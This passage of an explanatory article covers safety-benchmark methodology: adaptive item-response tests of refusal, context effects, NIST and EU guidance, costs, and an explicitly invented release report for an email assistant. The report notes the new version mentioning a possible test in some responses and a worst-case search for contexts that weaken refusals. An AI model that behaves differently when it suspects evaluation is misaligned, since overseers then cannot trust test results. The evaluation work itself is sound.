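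The evidence for refusal strictness is better, and it supports reporting refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately. Models that scored well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to score badly on OR-Bench-Hard, so averaging the three scores cancels out much of what they measure.

The researchers then built an adaptive test, which repeatedly picks the most informative item for its current estimate of the model and updates the estimate after each response. They tried it on models they had not used to estimate item difficulty. With about ten items, the test estimated scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items. Its model rankings correlated with those from the full benchmarks at 0.92 to 0.94, and the cost fell by 97% to 99%. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) also found large savings, on six benchmarks.

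Evaluators could use the calls saved this way to test more contexts. HarmBench had 296 usable items, so running it once takes 296 calls, about as many as running ten items in each of 29 contexts (290). Evaluators without estimates of item difficulty can still save many calls by choosing items at random, because by 50 items random selection matched or beat the adaptive test on five of the eight benchmarks.

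Ten items are too few to compare two similar models in one context. The models in the study ranged from about a billion to about a trillion parameters, and such different models are easy to rank. Even with 40 items per benchmark, 41 of the 8,911 possible pairs were indistinguishable on every benchmark. In 24 of these pairs, both models came from the same developer, and a company makes this kind of comparison before an update. Testing ten items in each of 29 contexts helps because it yields 290 responses per version.

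The saving also depends on item difficulties staying the same in the new contexts. Suppose a long thread about refunds makes fake reviews seem routine and raises that request's difficulty from 0 to 1.5. A model with θ = 1 then declines it 27% of the time instead of 88%. If the thread made every request harder to refuse by the same amount, this would be the effect the evaluator wants to measure. But if it mainly affects this request, a ten-item test that includes it will show a much larger fall than the full benchmark would. School testers call a similar problem *differential item functioning*, where an item is harder for one group than for another with the same ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore say that each new setting needs its own calibration and validation.

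Re-estimating item difficulties requires testing many models, so a company with only two versions of one model can't do it. It can instead run all 296 items in three of the 29 contexts and check whether the short test predicts the full scores. It should also use the same ten items in every context. An adaptive test might pick different items in different contexts, and comparisons would then depend on item difficulties that nobody had checked in those contexts.

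When the researchers sent the same items to the same hosted models again, the labels changed on a median of 2.8% of items for Do-Not-Answer and 25% for TruthfulQA, which used a different grader. An evaluator using a fixed set of contexts therefore needs to measure how much the labels vary between identical runs before treating a change as real.

### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance mostly covers context under other names, such as prompt sensitivity and external validity (whether results hold outside the test). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, published a draft on benchmark tests of language models in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the comment period closed on 31 March. As of early December, NIST does not appear to have published a final version.

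Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the passages of the draft that come closest to discussing irrelevant context. In them, NIST warns that differences in prompt format or task conditions "may introduce random or systematic variations" that the analysis doesn't account for, and says that high-stakes assessments may focus on best-case or worst-case behaviour. The Princeton researchers want NIST to have evaluators run every task several times while deliberately varying the wording, data formats and technical faults. Evaluators could also vary unrelated documents in the same way.

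In NIST's finished companion report on statistics, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend models that split the variation in benchmark results into its sources and estimate item difficulty. An evaluator could add context to such a model as another source of variation. Two newer drafts cover related topics. One, described in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), helps organizations build their own evaluations. The other, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is about studies of how much a model helps people with a task, and is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

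The International Network's guidance, which its ten members completed in July 2026, is closer to the design above. It recommends test conditions that resemble real use as far as practical, averages for typical performance, and worst-case statistics for risk. But it gives no advice on unrelated text in the prompt, and it excludes refusal tests, agents and tests of how a model tends to behave. Of the safety scores discussed so far, it therefore applies mainly to accuracy on dangerous-capability questions.

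The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. The underlying rules took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Code's safety chapter is for the most advanced models, and its chairs expected it to cover only about 5 to 15 companies.

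The International Network's guidance notes that Appendix 3 of that chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), evaluators must also elicit a model's abilities in ways that match both its expected use context and the abilities of people who might misuse it. "Context" here means the circumstances of use, which is broader than the text in a prompt. Still, a company would struggle to show external validity with bare requests if its model usually works with long histories. The chapter applies to models and not to the systems built on them (*Code of Practice for GPAI*, 2025), so it might bind the supplier of the email assistant's model but not the company that sells the assistant.

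### Endless contexts and limited money

An evaluator can estimate an average score by sampling contexts, even though nobody could list every context that a user might create. The margin of error depends on how many contexts the evaluator draws and how much scores vary between them, and hardly at all on how many exist. Similarly, a poll of 1,000 people is about as precise for a large country as for a small one.

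The objection is much stronger against claims about limits, because no search can cover an endless set of contexts. An evaluator can report only what the search tried and what it found. Even an average may become outdated, because customers may start to use the assistant differently. A report should state the period it covers, and the company should draw a new sample from time to time.

The cost depends mainly on whether the model only answers or also acts. A design with 24 random sessions, eight fixed ones and an empty context, with 40 harmful and 40 harmless requests for each of two versions, needs

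33 × 80 × 2 = 5,280 responses

If each prompt contains 50,000 tokens and the provider charges $2 per million, processing the prompts costs about $530. Paying staff to check 24 sessions for relevant messages may well cost more. But if an agent rereads its whole history at each of 100 steps, the processing cost would rise to around $53,000, although many providers charge less for repeated text.

The International Network considers it an open question what evaluators with little money should prioritize. If cutting requests per context doesn't save enough, the company can narrow the claim or have the assistant clear its history after every email.

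### A model report

The company, its assistant and all the numbers in this example are invented.

The company tested whether version 4 of its email assistant declines requests for petty fraud about as often as version 3 in customers' ordinary work from September to November 2026. It randomly sampled 24 sessions from customers who had agreed to take part and gave both versions the same 40 harmful and 40 harmless requests in each session. One fixed grader labelled all the responses. Two staff members checked 150 of its labels and agreed with 144.

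Before the main run, the company set two conditions for release. The 90% interval for the average difference had to lie within 3 points of zero, and version 4 had to decline at least 70% of harmful requests in the worst context a search could find. The search tried 60 contexts with ten requests each. The company then reran the worst of these, along with the random session where version 4 scored lowest, collecting 200 new responses per version.

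| Result | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests declined, average of 24 random sessions | 91.0% | 89.9% |
| Range across those sessions | 80.0% to 100% | 75.0% to 97.5% |
| Version 4's lowest random session, rerun | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Worst context from the search, rerun | 71.5% | 62.0% |
| Empty context | 95.0% | 97.5% |
| Eight fixed sessions | 91.3% | 89.7% |
| Harmless requests declined, average of 24 random sessions | 4.0% | 4.4% |

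Version 4's refusal rate on harmful requests was 1.1 percentage points lower on average, with a 90% interval for the difference from −2.5 to +0.3, so it met the first condition. Version 3 had scored 91.6% on the fixed sessions in May, which gives no sign that the grader or the provider's service has changed since. Version 4 mentioned the possibility of a test in 3% of its responses to harmful requests.

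The interval allows for variation between sessions but treats the 40 requests as fixed, so the result may not hold for other kinds of fraud. The test also did not cover customers who declined to take part, or users who construct a context to get around the model's refusals.

Version 4 failed the second condition. The worst context was a thread of 180 messages about refunds, and the company doesn't yet know whether its length or its subject caused the poor result. It is keeping version 3 in service until it finds out.
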